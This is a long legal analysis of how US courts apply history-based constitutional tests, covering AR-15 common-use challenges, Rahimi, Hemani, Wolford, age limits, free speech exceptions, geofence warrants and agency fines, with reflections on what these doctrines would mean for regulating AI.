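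According to Bragg, Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Barrett revealed little about how they would vote. Four other justices had shown interest in the challengers' position in an earlier case, so the challengers may need to win over only one of these two.

News organizations drew different conclusions from the oral argument. ABC News expected a majority against the bans in *Supreme Court appears likely to strike bans on AR-15 assault-style guns* (2026), and Reason counted five justices, including Barrett, who seemed inclined that way. CBS News described a close division. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans*, thought the Court was generally sceptical of the bans but that Roberts and Barrett seemed unwilling to accept the challengers' arguments. Questions at oral argument are weak evidence of votes, and the Court is not expected to rule until 2027.

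For new weapons, a court's reasoning may matter more than the result. Kris Brown, who leads the gun control group Brady, told Bragg that other restrictions would largely survive a ruling that AR-15s are too popular to ban. A broader ruling could endanger more laws, including limits on magazines.

### The defence of common use

Supporters of the common-use test think its dependence on popularity is a strength. They reason that a constitutional right is meant to put some choices beyond the government's reach, and a right to own only weapons that officials consider useful would not do that. Sauer and colleagues argue that citizens, not legislatures or judges, should decide which weapons suit their lawful purposes. Once millions of people have chosen a weapon, a legislature that bans it overrides their choice, which the Second Amendment was meant to prevent.

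They also argue that the law has followed popular weapons for centuries. English militia laws required men to own the arms of their day, and Parliament added swords to the list in the thirteenth century and an early long gun called the hagbut in the sixteenth. Nineteenth-century state courts protected what Tennessee's highest court called "the usual arms of the citizen," while allowing bans on weapons such as brass knuckles that they associated with brawls. This history supports extending the right to new weapons, but it gives less support to the idea that popularity alone defeats a ban, because a law requiring people to own muskets doesn't determine which other weapons a government may prohibit. The Second Circuit judges who heard the Connecticut case wrote separately that the challengers' test lacked historical support.

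Other areas of law also rely on what people ordinarily do. Whether material is legally obscene depends partly on contemporary community standards, and whether police surveillance counts as a search can depend on whether the public generally uses the same technology. A test based on common practice can therefore be workable, but the objection about timing remains, since a law can shape those practices too.

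The Second Circuit worried that a nuclear warhead would gain constitutional protection if it became popular. Sauer and colleagues reply that no reasonable person would use one for self-defence, so it could never come into common use for that purpose. This is persuasive about warheads, but it depends on judging whether the weapon suits self-defence. For a less extreme weapon, that judgment would look much like officials assessing how useful the weapon is, which the common-use test is supposed to prevent.

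For new arms, they suggest that judges look at legislative practice instead of sales figures. If Congress and a significant majority of states have long banned a weapon, it is probably not in common use, and if they have long allowed it, it probably is. This avoids disputes over surveys, but it makes the dependence on earlier laws explicit.

They make an exception for weapons with no settled tradition either way. A government should not win just because it banned a weapon soon after it reached the market. For these weapons, judges may need to use the nuanced approach and ask whether the new weapon is more like those legislatures have historically banned or those the law has protected.

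This answers half of the circularity objection, because an early ban is no longer valid just because it kept the weapon from becoming common. But judges must then rely on analogy, which the test of common use was supposed to replace. A judge comparing the first stun gun with older weapons would have to decide whether to emphasize its electric shock, its use in self-defence or the fact that it rarely kills. The other half of the objection remains. If no government acts while the weapon is new, people may buy so many that courts strike down a later ban, even if the weapon's dangers have become clearer by then.

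### A technology with a billion users

No court has applied common use to AI, but the gun cases suggest that a popularity rule could leave legislatures little time to restrict a technology that spreads quickly. Connecticut's first restrictions on AR-15s came 37 years after the rifle was developed. A product that started with a million users and grew tenfold each year would reach a billion in three years, and a legislature that meets every second year might hold only one regular session in that time.

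The rule would encourage legislatures to act before they knew much. A government that waited for evidence of harm could lose the power to ban the product, but if it acted at once, it could at least argue by analogy. Companies would have an incentive to give the product away quickly and widely, because each new user would strengthen their legal position.

Judges would also have to decide whether to count everyone who uses a product or only those who use a particular ability. A billion people might use an AI system to write letters or answer questions, and only a few hundred to look for weaknesses in digital signatures. If judges count everyone who uses the product, its popularity would also protect its ability to break codes. If they count only the people who use that ability, it would be rare and easier to restrict. The choice resembles the one between "handguns" and "handguns without serial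 numbers." But people have to choose to buy a new gun, whereas a company can add an ability to software that a billion people already use, and most of them may never know it is there.

The defence of common use would still matter to some extent. If a billion people rely on a product, a ban would take something valuable from them, and their choice to use it is evidence that it is useful. But that choice is much weaker evidence about a dangerous ability of the product that most of them never chose or used, especially when the people at risk are not the users.

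## Rulings on who may have guns and where

Whether a weapon is in common use rarely decides a case about who may have guns or where. The people in these cases usually want ordinary handguns, which the Second Amendment plainly covers, so judges have to compare the modern law with old ones. The Supreme Court has reviewed three such comparisons since *Bruen*, and in each it could show lower courts how close a historical analogue must be.

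### The Fifth Circuit's ruling in Rahimi

In December 2019, Zackey Rahimi argued with his girlfriend, the mother of his young child, in a Texas parking lot. He dragged her to his car, shoved her in, hitting her head on the dashboard, and fired a gun as she fled. A state court then issued a restraining order, finding that he was a credible threat to her or the child. He later threatened another woman with a gun, and police suspected him of at least five shootings. They searched his home and found a pistol, a rifle and a copy of the order. Rahimi pleaded guilty to having guns while under such an order, which federal law forbids, but argued that the ban was unconstitutional.

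The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed with him in 2023. The government first argued that the Second Amendment protects only "law-abiding, responsible citizens," a phrase from *Heller*. The judges replied that Congress could then disarm almost anyone, including speeders and people who don't recycle, by calling them irresponsible. The Supreme Court later rejected the government's argument about responsibility too.

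The Fifth Circuit separately considered three groups of old laws that the government also offered. Some laws had disarmed whole classes of people, such as those who refused to swear loyalty during the Revolution, but the judges thought these laws protected the political order rather than individuals from each other. "Going armed" laws punished people who terrified the public with weapons, but only after a criminal conviction. Surety laws came closest because they protected a particular person from a feared attack, but a man who posted a bond under them kept his guns. The government lost because no single old law matched the modern one in both purpose and burden. Judge James Ho added in a concurrence, which Reason quoted in *Fifth Circuit Holds People Can't Be Disarmed Just Based on Civil Restraining Order*, that the founders saw no conflict between the right to bear arms and the government's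 role in protecting people from violence.

### Surety laws as a precedent for prevention

In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the surety and going armed laws that that court had found inadequate.

Surety laws descended from a medieval English system in which men formed groups of ten and each answered for the others' conduct. By the eighteenth century, a magistrate could order a person suspected of future misbehaviour to post a bond or go to jail. He would lose the bond if he broke the peace. Wives could demand sureties against violent husbands. In 1790, for example, Tapping Reeve ordered a Connecticut judge to post a bond of £1,000 after the judge's wife, Susannah Wyllys Strong, complained about him.

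The English jurist William Blackstone called this "preventive justice," and it is good evidence that early Americans accepted limits on people who had not yet committed a crime. But the laws had safeguards. Under an 1836 Massachusetts statute, someone with reasonable cause to fear harm had to complain, and a magistrate took evidence and let the accused respond. The bond could last no more than six months at a time, and a man who needed his weapons for self-defence could obtain an exception. Surety laws therefore support restricting a particular person after a hearing much more than they support restricting everyone in advance, which is why they were not enough to uphold New York's licensing law in *Bruen*.

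Roberts thought the modern ban had the same purpose as both sets of old laws: to stop people who threatened others with violence. He also found the burdens similar. Like the old laws, the ban depended on a court's finding about a particular person, and like a surety bond, it was temporary. The going armed laws allowed imprisonment, so he reasoned that the lesser penalty of temporarily taking a person's guns must also be permissible.

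Justice Thomas, who wrote *Bruen* and was the only dissenter in the U.S. Supreme Court, objected that the majority had combined parts of two kinds of old law when neither matched the ban in both purpose and burden. The surety laws let a man keep his guns if he posted the bond, and the going armed laws punished conduct that had already happened, so neither alone was a close precedent for taking someone's guns to prevent a future attack. One can reasonably reply that the same principle may appear in several laws, but combining laws makes the government's task much easier.

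Five of the eight justices in the majority also wrote separately. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kagan, still preferred means-end scrutiny, while Justice Kavanaugh defended the use of history and precedent. Justice Barrett warned that demanding very specific analogues assumes early legislatures used all the power they had. Justice Gorsuch cautioned against reading the decision too broadly, and Justice Jackson blamed the Court itself for the confusion in the lower courts, Courthouse News reported. Justice Thomas, who wrote *Bruen*, applied it in his dissent much as the Fifth Circuit had, which gives Jackson's view some support.

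### Why the drunkard laws failed in Hemani

Federal law bans nine categories of people from having guns, including unlawful users of controlled substances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026). In 2022, federal agents who suspected Ali Hemani and his family of terrorism-related activities searched their home in Texas. He handed over a gun, showed the agents some marijuana and told them he used it about every other day. More than six months later, the government charged him only with having a gun while being an unlawful user, which carries up to 15 years in prison.

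The government argued that the ban applied automatically to anyone who regularly used any amount of any controlled substance outside its prescribed purpose. That would include a student who often took a friend's Adderall to study for exams. The government compared the ban to three kinds of law that had covered "habitual drunkards." Vagrancy laws sent them to workhouses or jails, other laws gave them guardians or committed them to asylums, and surety laws made them post bonds for good behaviour.

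Writing for seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, Gorsuch found that the comparison failed first because the historical laws covered different people. A habitual drunkard in early America was someone who drank so much that he could not manage his own affairs. One Pennsylvania court described a man who was drunk half the time. Regular drinkers such as John Adams, who had a tankard of hard cider with breakfast, did not usually qualify. Even the American Temperance Society called people who drank 12 ounces of hard liquor a day "occasional drunkards." The government did not know how much marijuana Hemani used or how it affected him, and insisted that this did not matter.

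The laws also had different purposes. The government said that both the old and new laws protected the public from violent people. But the vagrancy laws mostly targeted people who did not work, and some listed fiddlers and beggars alongside drunkards. Legislatures passed the guardianship and asylum laws largely to reform drunkards and save their families from ruin. The surety laws were for good behaviour and dealt with scandal, which could include eavesdropping, while the main surety laws in *Rahimi* required a threat of violence. That distinction is not clear-cut, since Roberts had noted in *Rahimi* that wives also demanded good-behaviour sureties against their husbands.

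The old laws also differed in procedure. A vagrant normally went to the workhouse only after a conviction, and a drunkard got a guardian only after a court hearing. The modern ban took effect without a hearing, as soon as someone became an unlawful user. The government answered that the defendant would get a full trial before going to prison, but by then he would already have lost the right to keep a gun. The government could also point out that the old laws allowed confinement, which is harsher than disarmament. That kind of argument had helped it in *Rahimi*, but it did not make up for the missing hearing here.

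Alito, joined by Kagan, voted against the government on the first ground alone. He agreed that laws about people incapacitated by drink could not justify disarming someone who merely used marijuana regularly. He added that marijuana today is like alcohol at the founding, because many people use it and law enforcement widely tolerates it. This reasoning, like common use, makes the strength of an analogy depend partly on how popular something has become.

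The unanimous result is weaker evidence that the justices share a method than it seems, because the government made its own case hard to defend by choosing to prove only how often Hemani used marijuana. The Court left open prosecutions that rest on proof of danger, as well as bans on addicts and on people who are currently intoxicated.

Gorsuch also doubted that the ban targeted dangerous people. It relied on a drug list that Congress had created to protect public health, and the government had largely stopped prosecuting marijuana users. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, agreed that the prosecution failed under *Bruen* but pointed out that this part of the opinion looked like means-end scrutiny. She was right, because asking whether a law covers the people it is supposed to cover is asking how well it serves its purpose, and the answer doesn't come from eighteenth-century history.

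Jackson called the history test unworkable and gave the federal gun ban for felons as an example. Courts agreed almost completely about that ban in the first year after *Bruen*, but by the end of 2025 they were divided. The Third Circuit had ruled for the man who lied to get food stamps, and the Fifth Circuit had ruled for a man who failed to pay child support. The Eighth and Ninth Circuits had refused to make exceptions for nonviolent felons.

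### Hunting laws and shops in Wolford

The Supreme Court decided *Wolford et al. v. Lopez, Attorney General of Hawaii* (2026) a week after *Hemani*, with the six Republican appointees on one side and the three Democratic appointees on the other. People lawfully carrying guns can normally enter a shop that is open to the public unless the owner objects. Hawaii reversed that default by requiring people with carry licences to get the owner's express permission, given by a sign or in words, before bringing a handgun onto private property. Owners could still decide either way, but many would never think to put up a sign.

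Hawaii relied mainly on colonial laws against carrying guns on other people's land without permission. The earliest, from Pennsylvania in 1721, covered "improved or inclosed" plantation land. New Jersey, Maryland and New York passed similar laws. A second New Jersey law, passed in 1771, applied to any land on which the owner paid taxes. Hawaii also cited an 1893 Oregon law against armed trespass and an 1865 Louisiana law that required the owner's consent to carry guns on "premises or plantations."

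Alito assumed for the sake of argument that people had accepted the colonial laws and that some of the land was open to the public, but he still found the laws too different. They protected land where people could find game, not gas stations and grocery stores, and were meant to prevent the harms of unauthorized hunting, such as theft of game and stray gunfire. They had little effect on self-defence. He dismissed the Oregon law as a single late statute of uncertain scope. The Louisiana law was neither widespread nor widely accepted, and it belonged to the Black Codes, which southern legislatures passed after the Civil War to keep freed slaves subordinate.

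Kagan, in dissent, thought the "how" was identical, because both the old and new laws barred people from carrying guns on someone else's property unless the owner allowed it. She found the "why" close enough, since both responded to harm that armed people can cause there. Legislators in 1721 were worried about poachers, but she didn't think a modern legislature had to share that worry.

Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, argued that the case was about property. Everyone agreed that an owner may keep guns out, so she did not see why the Second Amendment should determine how an owner gives consent. The majority answered that states cannot use property rules to get around constitutional rights, just as they cannot use them to restrict speech. Jackson also thought Hawaii had enough historical support. She cited evidence that the 1771 law covered taverns and blacksmiths' shops. Alito replied that New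 Jersey then taxed only improved land, and that the law dealt with improved land closed to the public.

On the Louisiana law, Jackson distinguished between a state that lacked the power to require consent and one that had the power but used it to oppress Black people. Only a lack of power would show that such a rule violated the Second Amendment. She wanted the majority to explain how judges should decide which parts of history to exclude, though she did not ask courts to accept the Black Codes as analogues. Barrett answered that even if the Louisiana law counted, its purpose was to force freed slaves back into plantation work, and that Hawaii did not claim a similar purpose.

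Barrett also tried to set the level of generality. She agreed with Jackson that "poaching" was too narrow, but thought Hawaii's principle, that a state may protect owners' control over who enters, was too broad. She read the old laws to show that a state may use focused rules in specific places where people are prone to misuse guns. Hawaii's law failed because it covered all private property and did not address any particular misuse. This was the most careful attempt in the case to explain how to draw a principle from an old law, but no other justice joined that part of her opinion.

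Jackson objected that Barrett had replaced the purpose Hawaii gave for its law. The legislature had said it wanted to respect property owners' right to choose, whereas Barrett said the reason was public dislike of carrying guns. If judges may restate the purpose of the new law as well as the old one, Jackson wrote, the test becomes a "shell game." Hawaii had itself written in its brief that most residents did not want concealed guns in businesses at all, so Barrett did not invent this purpose. But a law can have both purposes, and the Court has not said which one a judge should compare.

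### Whether the three rulings fit together

The results are consistent with the principle that a government may restrict guns in response to a specific danger, but not because it distrusts gun owners in general. A court had found that Rahimi was a threat. Nobody had made a similar finding about Hemani, and Hawaii had not limited its rule to places with a particular risk.

The reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Court was most lenient in *Rahimi*, where it described the old laws' purpose broadly and combined two kinds of law to match the modern law's burden. In *Hemani* it examined definitions, motives and procedures in detail. In *Wolford* the old and new rules worked in much the same way, but the majority narrowly described the old purpose and the places covered. If Roberts had been equally specific in *Rahimi*, he might have said the going armed laws addressed terror in public. Those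 laws would then have given less support to disarming a man in his own home.

Alito offered one explanation in *Wolford*, writing that the comparison in *Rahimi* called for more difficult judgment because the conduct, having a gun while under a domestic-violence restraining order, was "distinctively modern." Roberts had not relied on novelty, however, and had written that the Court had "no trouble" rejecting Rahimi's challenge. Thomas had treated violence between individuals as an old problem in his *Rahimi* dissent, but he joined Alito's opinion two years later. Whether the case involved something new depends on whether a judge describes it in terms of the restraining orders, which are modern, or the violence, which is old.

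The number of people affected may be a better explanation. The ban in *Rahimi* applied to people under particular court orders, while the government's theory in *Hemani* covered millions of marijuana users and Hawaii's rule covered every licensed carrier. A judge could reasonably demand a closer match when a law burdens more people. The Court has not adopted that rule, though, and applying it would require judges to weigh burdens in a way that *Bruen* discouraged.

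The Supreme Court clarified in *Wolford* that a government may rely on a single analogue or a group of them. This largely answers Thomas's objection in *Rahimi* to combining laws, and he joined the *Wolford* opinion.

### Buyers aged 18 to 20

Federal appeals courts still disagreed about age limits after *Rahimi*. Within a year of the decision, six had ruled on laws that set a minimum age of 21, and they split three to three.

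| Court and case | Law | Main reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth Circuit, *Worth* (2024) | Minnesota, permits to carry handguns | No showing that the age group is a threat | Struck down |
| Tenth Circuit, *Rocky Mountain Gun Owners* (2024) | Colorado, gun purchases | Conditions on sales are presumptively lawful | Upheld |
| Third Circuit, *Lara* (2025) | Pennsylvania, carrying guns during an emergency | Founding-era militia laws armed young men | Struck down |
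| Fifth Circuit, *Reese* (2025) | Federal, handgun purchases from dealers | Founding-era militia laws armed young men | Struck down |
| Eleventh Circuit, *NRA v. Bondi* (2025) | Florida, gun purchases | Old contract rules and later sales bans | Upheld |
| Fourth Circuit, *McCoy* (2025) | Federal, handgun purchases from dealers | Old contract rules and later sales bans | Upheld |

Some of these rulings are compatible. Courts struck down both limits on carrying guns but upheld three of the four limits on buying them, and a 19-year-old who cannot buy a gun may still get one from a parent. But *Reese* and *McCoy* concerned the same federal statute, so differences between the laws cannot explain why those two rulings conflict.

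Both courts emphasized old laws that also featured in the dispute over Florida's ban. The Fifth Circuit relied on the 1792 law that required militiamen to be armed from the age of 18. The Fourth Circuit relied on the contract rules for people under 21, which made merchants reluctant to sell to them on credit. It also cited laws from the second half of the nineteenth century in which about twenty jurisdictions restricted sales of weapons to minors.

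The contract rule is a weak analogue by the standard the Court used in *Hemani*, because it protected young buyers from bad bargains rather than protecting the public. The militia law isn't decisive either, because trusting an 18-year-old with a musket under an officer's command is different from letting him buy any gun. The later sales bans match the modern laws much better, but the Fifth Circuit considered them too late to count. In all four of its main rulings since 2022, the Supreme Court has declined to decide whether 1791 or 1868 is the key date.

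*Hemani* could help either side in a challenge to an age limit on guns. The challenger can point out that the limit, like the ban on drug users having guns, applies without any finding that the person is dangerous. But Gorsuch wrote that the decision did not rule out gun bans for groups that a legislature believes present a special danger of misuse, and a state could argue that 18-year-olds are such a group.

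## History-based tests outside gun law

Judges also look to history under several constitutional provisions that apply to AI statutes, but a law without a historical analogue survives more often under those provisions than in a gun case.

### Exceptions to free speech

The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech," but governments have long punished some kinds of speech, including fraud, defamation, obscenity and incitement. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the government asked the Supreme Court to add depictions of animal cruelty to that list. A jury had convicted Robert Stevens of selling dogfighting videos under a 1999 federal law against selling such depictions. The government argued that courts could declare a category of speech unprotected by weighing its value against its harm to society. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for eight justices, called that argument "startling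 and dangerous." He held that a category is unprotected only if the country has historically treated it that way, though he allowed that courts may not yet have identified every historical exception.

The result depended on the level of generality at which Roberts looked for a tradition. Americans had banned cruelty to animals since colonial times, so the problem was old, but he found no tradition of banning depictions of it. He had good reason to look for laws about speech, since the amendment protects speech. But this choice makes a new exception very hard to prove, because even an old law against harmful conduct doesn't count as a precedent for a law against depicting it.

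The Court had been less strict in 1982, when it held that child pornography is unprotected and openly weighed the material's value against its harm. Roberts explained in *Stevens* that the earlier case fitted an older exception for speech integral to a crime, because making the images requires abusing a child. So a government may not need a new exception if it can attach the speech to an old one. But in 2002 the Court refused to treat computer-generated images as child pornography when no real child was involved.

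A law against certain AI-generated content would raise the same questions if courts treat the content as speech. A ban on using cloned voices to trick people out of money fits the old exception for fraud. A ban on AI-generated sexual images of fictional children would conflict with the 2002 ruling unless the images were legally obscene. A rule that forbids a model to give detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus is harder to classify. The government could argue that the instructions are an integral part of a crime, but that description fits poorly when the user is a researcher who never commits one. If the argument failed, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

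### Video games and fairy tales

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied *Stevens* to a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. At oral argument, Justice Alito joked that Justice Scalia wanted to know what James Madison thought about video games. Scalia replied that he wanted to know what Madison thought about violence. In effect, they disagreed about the level of generality at which to ask the historical question.

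Scalia wrote the majority opinion and found no tradition of shielding children from violent stories. He cited the Grimms' fairy tales, in which Snow White's stepmother has to dance in red-hot slippers until she dies, and Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven. He also noted that adults had worried in turn about dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books. He did not think interactivity made games different, because children had been choosing the endings of some printed stories since 1969. California lost under strict scrutiny because its studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused it.

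Alito, joined by Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He warned judges not to assume too quickly that a new technology is fundamentally the same as a familiar older one. He thought that a player who acts out a killing in a realistic virtual world may have a very different experience from someone who reads about one, and that some effects of a technology become apparent only with time.

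Justice Thomas dissented on historical grounds, arguing that founding-era parents had such complete authority over their children that freedom of speech did not include a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Scalia also favoured the Constitution's original meaning, but he looked at what children used to read rather than who controlled their reading.

Scalia's list of past panics is useful evidence because people predicted serious harm from each new medium, and legislatures would have restricted a great deal of harmless speech if courts had let them. But the list can't show that the next medium will be harmless too. The issue could return with laws that restrict children's use of AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Their conversations may cover only subjects that novels also cover, but unlike a novel, a chatbot can use what a child said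 last week to adjust its replies.

### History as the only test for speech

In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), the Supreme Court considered how much to rely on history in a speech case. Steve Elster wanted to register "Trump too small" as a trademark for use on shirts. Federal law forbids registering a living person's name without their consent, so the trademark office refused. All nine justices agreed that the refusal was constitutional but disagreed about why.

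Thomas wrote for the majority that trademark law had always restricted the use of other people's names and had always coexisted with the First Amendment. Five justices found this history enough to uphold the rule. Two of them, Kavanaugh and Roberts, added that a similar rule might be valid even without it.

Barrett thought the historical record did not support the whole rule, and that history should not be the sole test in any case. She pointed out that a rule making tradition decisive is itself a judge-made test. She would have asked whether the restriction was reasonable given the purpose of trademarks, which is to tell buyers who made a product. Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, also objected to relying on history alone and cited the lower courts' confusion over *Bruen* as a reason not to extend its method.

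Bracha (2025) argues in *Pointless IP* that the Supreme Court's recent reliance on original meaning and close reading of texts has produced perplexing results in three areas of intellectual property law.

*Elster* is most relevant to laws that give people control over AI copies of their voice or face. A government could compare these laws with old limits on using another person's name. But Elster lost only the benefits of trademark registration and could still print and sell his shirts, so the case gives less support to a law that bans such copies outright.

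### Phones and location data

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to look for evidence of a crime. When they arrest someone, however, they may search that person's belongings without one. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the government argued that a phone was no different from other things people carry, such as a wallet or a cigarette packet. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a Court that was unanimous on this point, compared that to equating a ride on horseback with a flight to the moon, because a phone holds far more private information than a pocketful of such items could.

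The government's more modest proposal was to let police look at any data whose paper equivalent they could have searched. Roberts called this an "analogue test" and rejected it because officers and judges would have to decide whether an email is equivalent to a letter, or a voicemail to a message slip. He thought people would be guessing for years. Eight years later, the Court required judges in gun cases to make much the same kind of comparison.

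*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned phone companies' records of which cell towers a phone has connected to. In the 1970s, the Court had held that people have no protected privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give that information to a company. The Court voted five to four not to extend that rule to a week of location records. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that such records reveal much more, and that people don't really choose to share them, since carrying a phone is part of modern life.

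In these rulings, the judge takes as a baseline the privacy people had when surveillance was expensive, and tries to preserve it. A constable could follow one suspect for a while, but no police force could track everyone and later look up where they had been. The legal scholar Orin Kerr calls this approach "equilibrium-adjustment." It does not require an old law about a similar device, so it is easier to apply to new technology than the gun test. But the judge still has to decide how much of that earlier privacy to preserve.

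### Geofence warrants in Chatrie

The Court returned to location data in June 2026, in a case about the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google supplied the names of those three, including Okello Chatrie.

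In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them and relied mainly on *Carpenter*. In that case, the phone company's records had located Timothy Carpenter about 101 times a day, in areas of up to four square miles. Google's Location History service typically recorded a position 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor a person was on. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit.

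Kagan also rejected two older analogies. The government cited a 1983 case in which police used a radio beeper to help follow a car for hours, and argued that two hours of location data was no more intrusive. She answered that the beeper was rudimentary and tracked the car only on public roads, while a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. She rejected the second analogy, to bank records, for the reasons the Court gave in *Carpenter*.

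The government added that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History, so those who did had made a choice. Kagan asked what percentage would be enough, and whether users would lose protection if a feature became less popular. Gun lawyers face similar questions about common use. But Kagan relied on popularity too, of smartphones in general rather than a single feature, when she stressed that more than nine in ten Americans own one.

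Gorsuch agreed with the result but considered the majority's test too vague to apply. He asked why a digital record of an hour or two invades privacy when an officer may follow the same person for just as long. He would have treated the data as one of Chatrie's "effects," a word in the amendment that meant personal property in the eighteenth century. Google described the information as the user's in its terms of service, and Chatrie could edit or delete it. Gorsuch's approach gives judges something more definite to look for, but it makes the right depend partly on a company's terms.

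Alito, in dissent, compared Google to a travel agency that advises a customer in return for keeping a record of the customer's trips. He wrote that for the country's first century, the customer could not have objected if a grand jury had demanded those records. The analogy is surprising from the justice who wrote the warning in *Brown*, because Google recorded its users' locations every two minutes and no travel agency did that. But Alito was also urging caution about new technology. Google changed its system in 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants, so he thought the Court was making sweeping statements about an obsolete procedure.

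The case shows how much a recent precedent helps. Kagan could compare two sets of phone records point by point, which is much easier than comparing a phone with a cigarette packet. Even so, the Fourth Circuit's judges, who also had *Carpenter* to work from, had split seven to seven on whether this was a search.

For AI, the ruling matters most for laws that give officials access to what users type. Kagan listed emails, documents, photographs and calendars as things people reasonably consider their own even when a company stores them, and conversations with a chatbot seem at least as private. A statute that let police demand, without a warrant, the names of everyone who had asked a model about a certain toxin would face serious constitutional doubt. *Carpenter*'s reasoning could also apply when police use AI to search years of camera footage that no human team could have watched.

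History also matters for inspections of AI companies. Officials may inspect some businesses without a warrant if the industry has a long record of close government supervision. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. AI developers have no comparable record, so a law allowing surprise inspections of their files would probably have to provide for a warrant or let the company object to a neutral official first.

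### Agency fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law." A judge applies it to a modern statute by asking whether the government's claim resembles one that the old courts of law would have heard. Courts of equity, which sat without juries, handled other matters and typically gave remedies such as injunctions.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a hedge fund manager was entitled to a jury after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined him in its own internal proceedings for misleading investors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the remedy mattered most. A civil penalty punishes the wrongdoer instead of restoring what the victim lost, which made it a matter for a court of law. The Court also found a "close relationship" between securities fraud and the old common-law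 claim of fraud, though it acknowledged the two were not identical.

Under the Seventh Amendment, resemblance to old law hurts the regulator because it can give the defendant a right to a jury. In 1977 the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. In *Jarkesy*, Roberts distinguished that case partly because the safety rules did not come from the common law and read like a detailed building code. An AI agency might therefore need a jury to fine a company for lying about a model's safety, since that resembles fraud, but not for failing to report a training run, which does not resemble any claim courts heard in 1791.

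That distinction is less secure than it sounds because it also depends on how generally a judge describes a rule. After *Jarkesy*, the Fifth Circuit compared a telecom company's failure to protect customers' location data with common-law negligence. Almost any safety rule resembles negligence if a judge describes it as a duty to take reasonable care.

The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit on another ground in June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four phone carriers to pay fines totalling about $196 million. The Court held 8–1 that no jury was needed at that stage because the orders were not binding. A carrier could refuse to pay, and the Justice Department would then have to prove the whole case to a jury. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could copy this design. Under it, an agency may investigate and propose a fine, so long as interest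 does not accrue, nobody is punished for not paying, and the agency does not hold the unpaid order against the company.

A careful drafter can therefore work around the jury right, though fines would take longer. The right should not stop a regulator from acting quickly against a dangerous model, since an order to halt its release would resemble an injunction. A regulator might also ask a court to take away a company's illegal profits. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) reported that on the same day the Court classed that remedy, which is based on the wrongdoer's gain, as equitable even when victims can't show a measurable financial loss.

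### Novelty as evidence against a law

In cases about the structure of government, some judges treat the lack of a historical precedent as a reason to doubt a law. The best-known example is *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). Congress had created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for good cause, and the President could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for good cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection from removal left the President with too little control over the board. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that perhaps the "most telling indication" of the problem was the lack of any historical precedent for such a body.

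Litman (2017), in *Debunking Antinovelty*, traced this argument to a passing observation in a 1992 case. Five years later, Scalia used it as a reason to strike down Congress's order that state law enforcement officers help carry out a federal gun law. He reasoned that if earlier Congresses had avoided such a "highly attractive power," they probably thought they did not have it. By 2017, every justice had joined an opinion that treated novelty as a sign of a constitutional defect.

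Litman replies that Congress has never used all of its powers, so the lack of earlier laws reveals little about whether it has a particular power. Passing a federal law is difficult, and members may not think of an idea or may prefer another policy. Courts can also deter Congress from legislating. In 1842 the Supreme Court suggested that Congress could not make states enforce federal law, which may have discouraged Congress from trying. If so, the congressional restraint that Scalia cited in 1997 was partly a result of the Court's own opinion.

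New technology is her clearest example, since Congress could not have regulated nuclear weapons, the internet or driverless cars before they existed. She concedes that new facts do less to justify a new form of legislation, but argues that a new subject may need one because import duties, which suited the salt trade in 1800, would be of little use for driverless cars.

Litman also doubts that judges can say consistently what counts as new. No statute is exactly like an earlier one, so a judge can always find a difference. In the 2010 case, the majority saw a tradition of giving officials one layer of protection from removal, and the board had more than that. The dissenters thought the board fit within a tradition of insulating some officials from the President.

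Defenders of the argument have a better justification than the one about silence. As an appeals judge, Kavanaugh suggested that precedents had already let Congress limit the President's control more than the Constitution was meant to allow. Courts can't undo all of those limits, but they can refuse to extend them. Litman finds this arbitrary, because a new arrangement may take no more power from the President than an old one that courts accept. That is a fair criticism of how the rule treats each new arrangement, but it doesn't rebut a judge who thinks the earlier precedents were mistakes.

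The Court has not taken her advice. In 2020 it repeated the line about historical precedent when it struck down the provision that protected the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal.

Litman limits her argument to federalism and the separation of powers, so it does not apply directly to gun cases. In individual-rights cases, a judge can look at what every state and town did, and inaction by hundreds of legislatures is harder to explain away than inaction by Congress alone.

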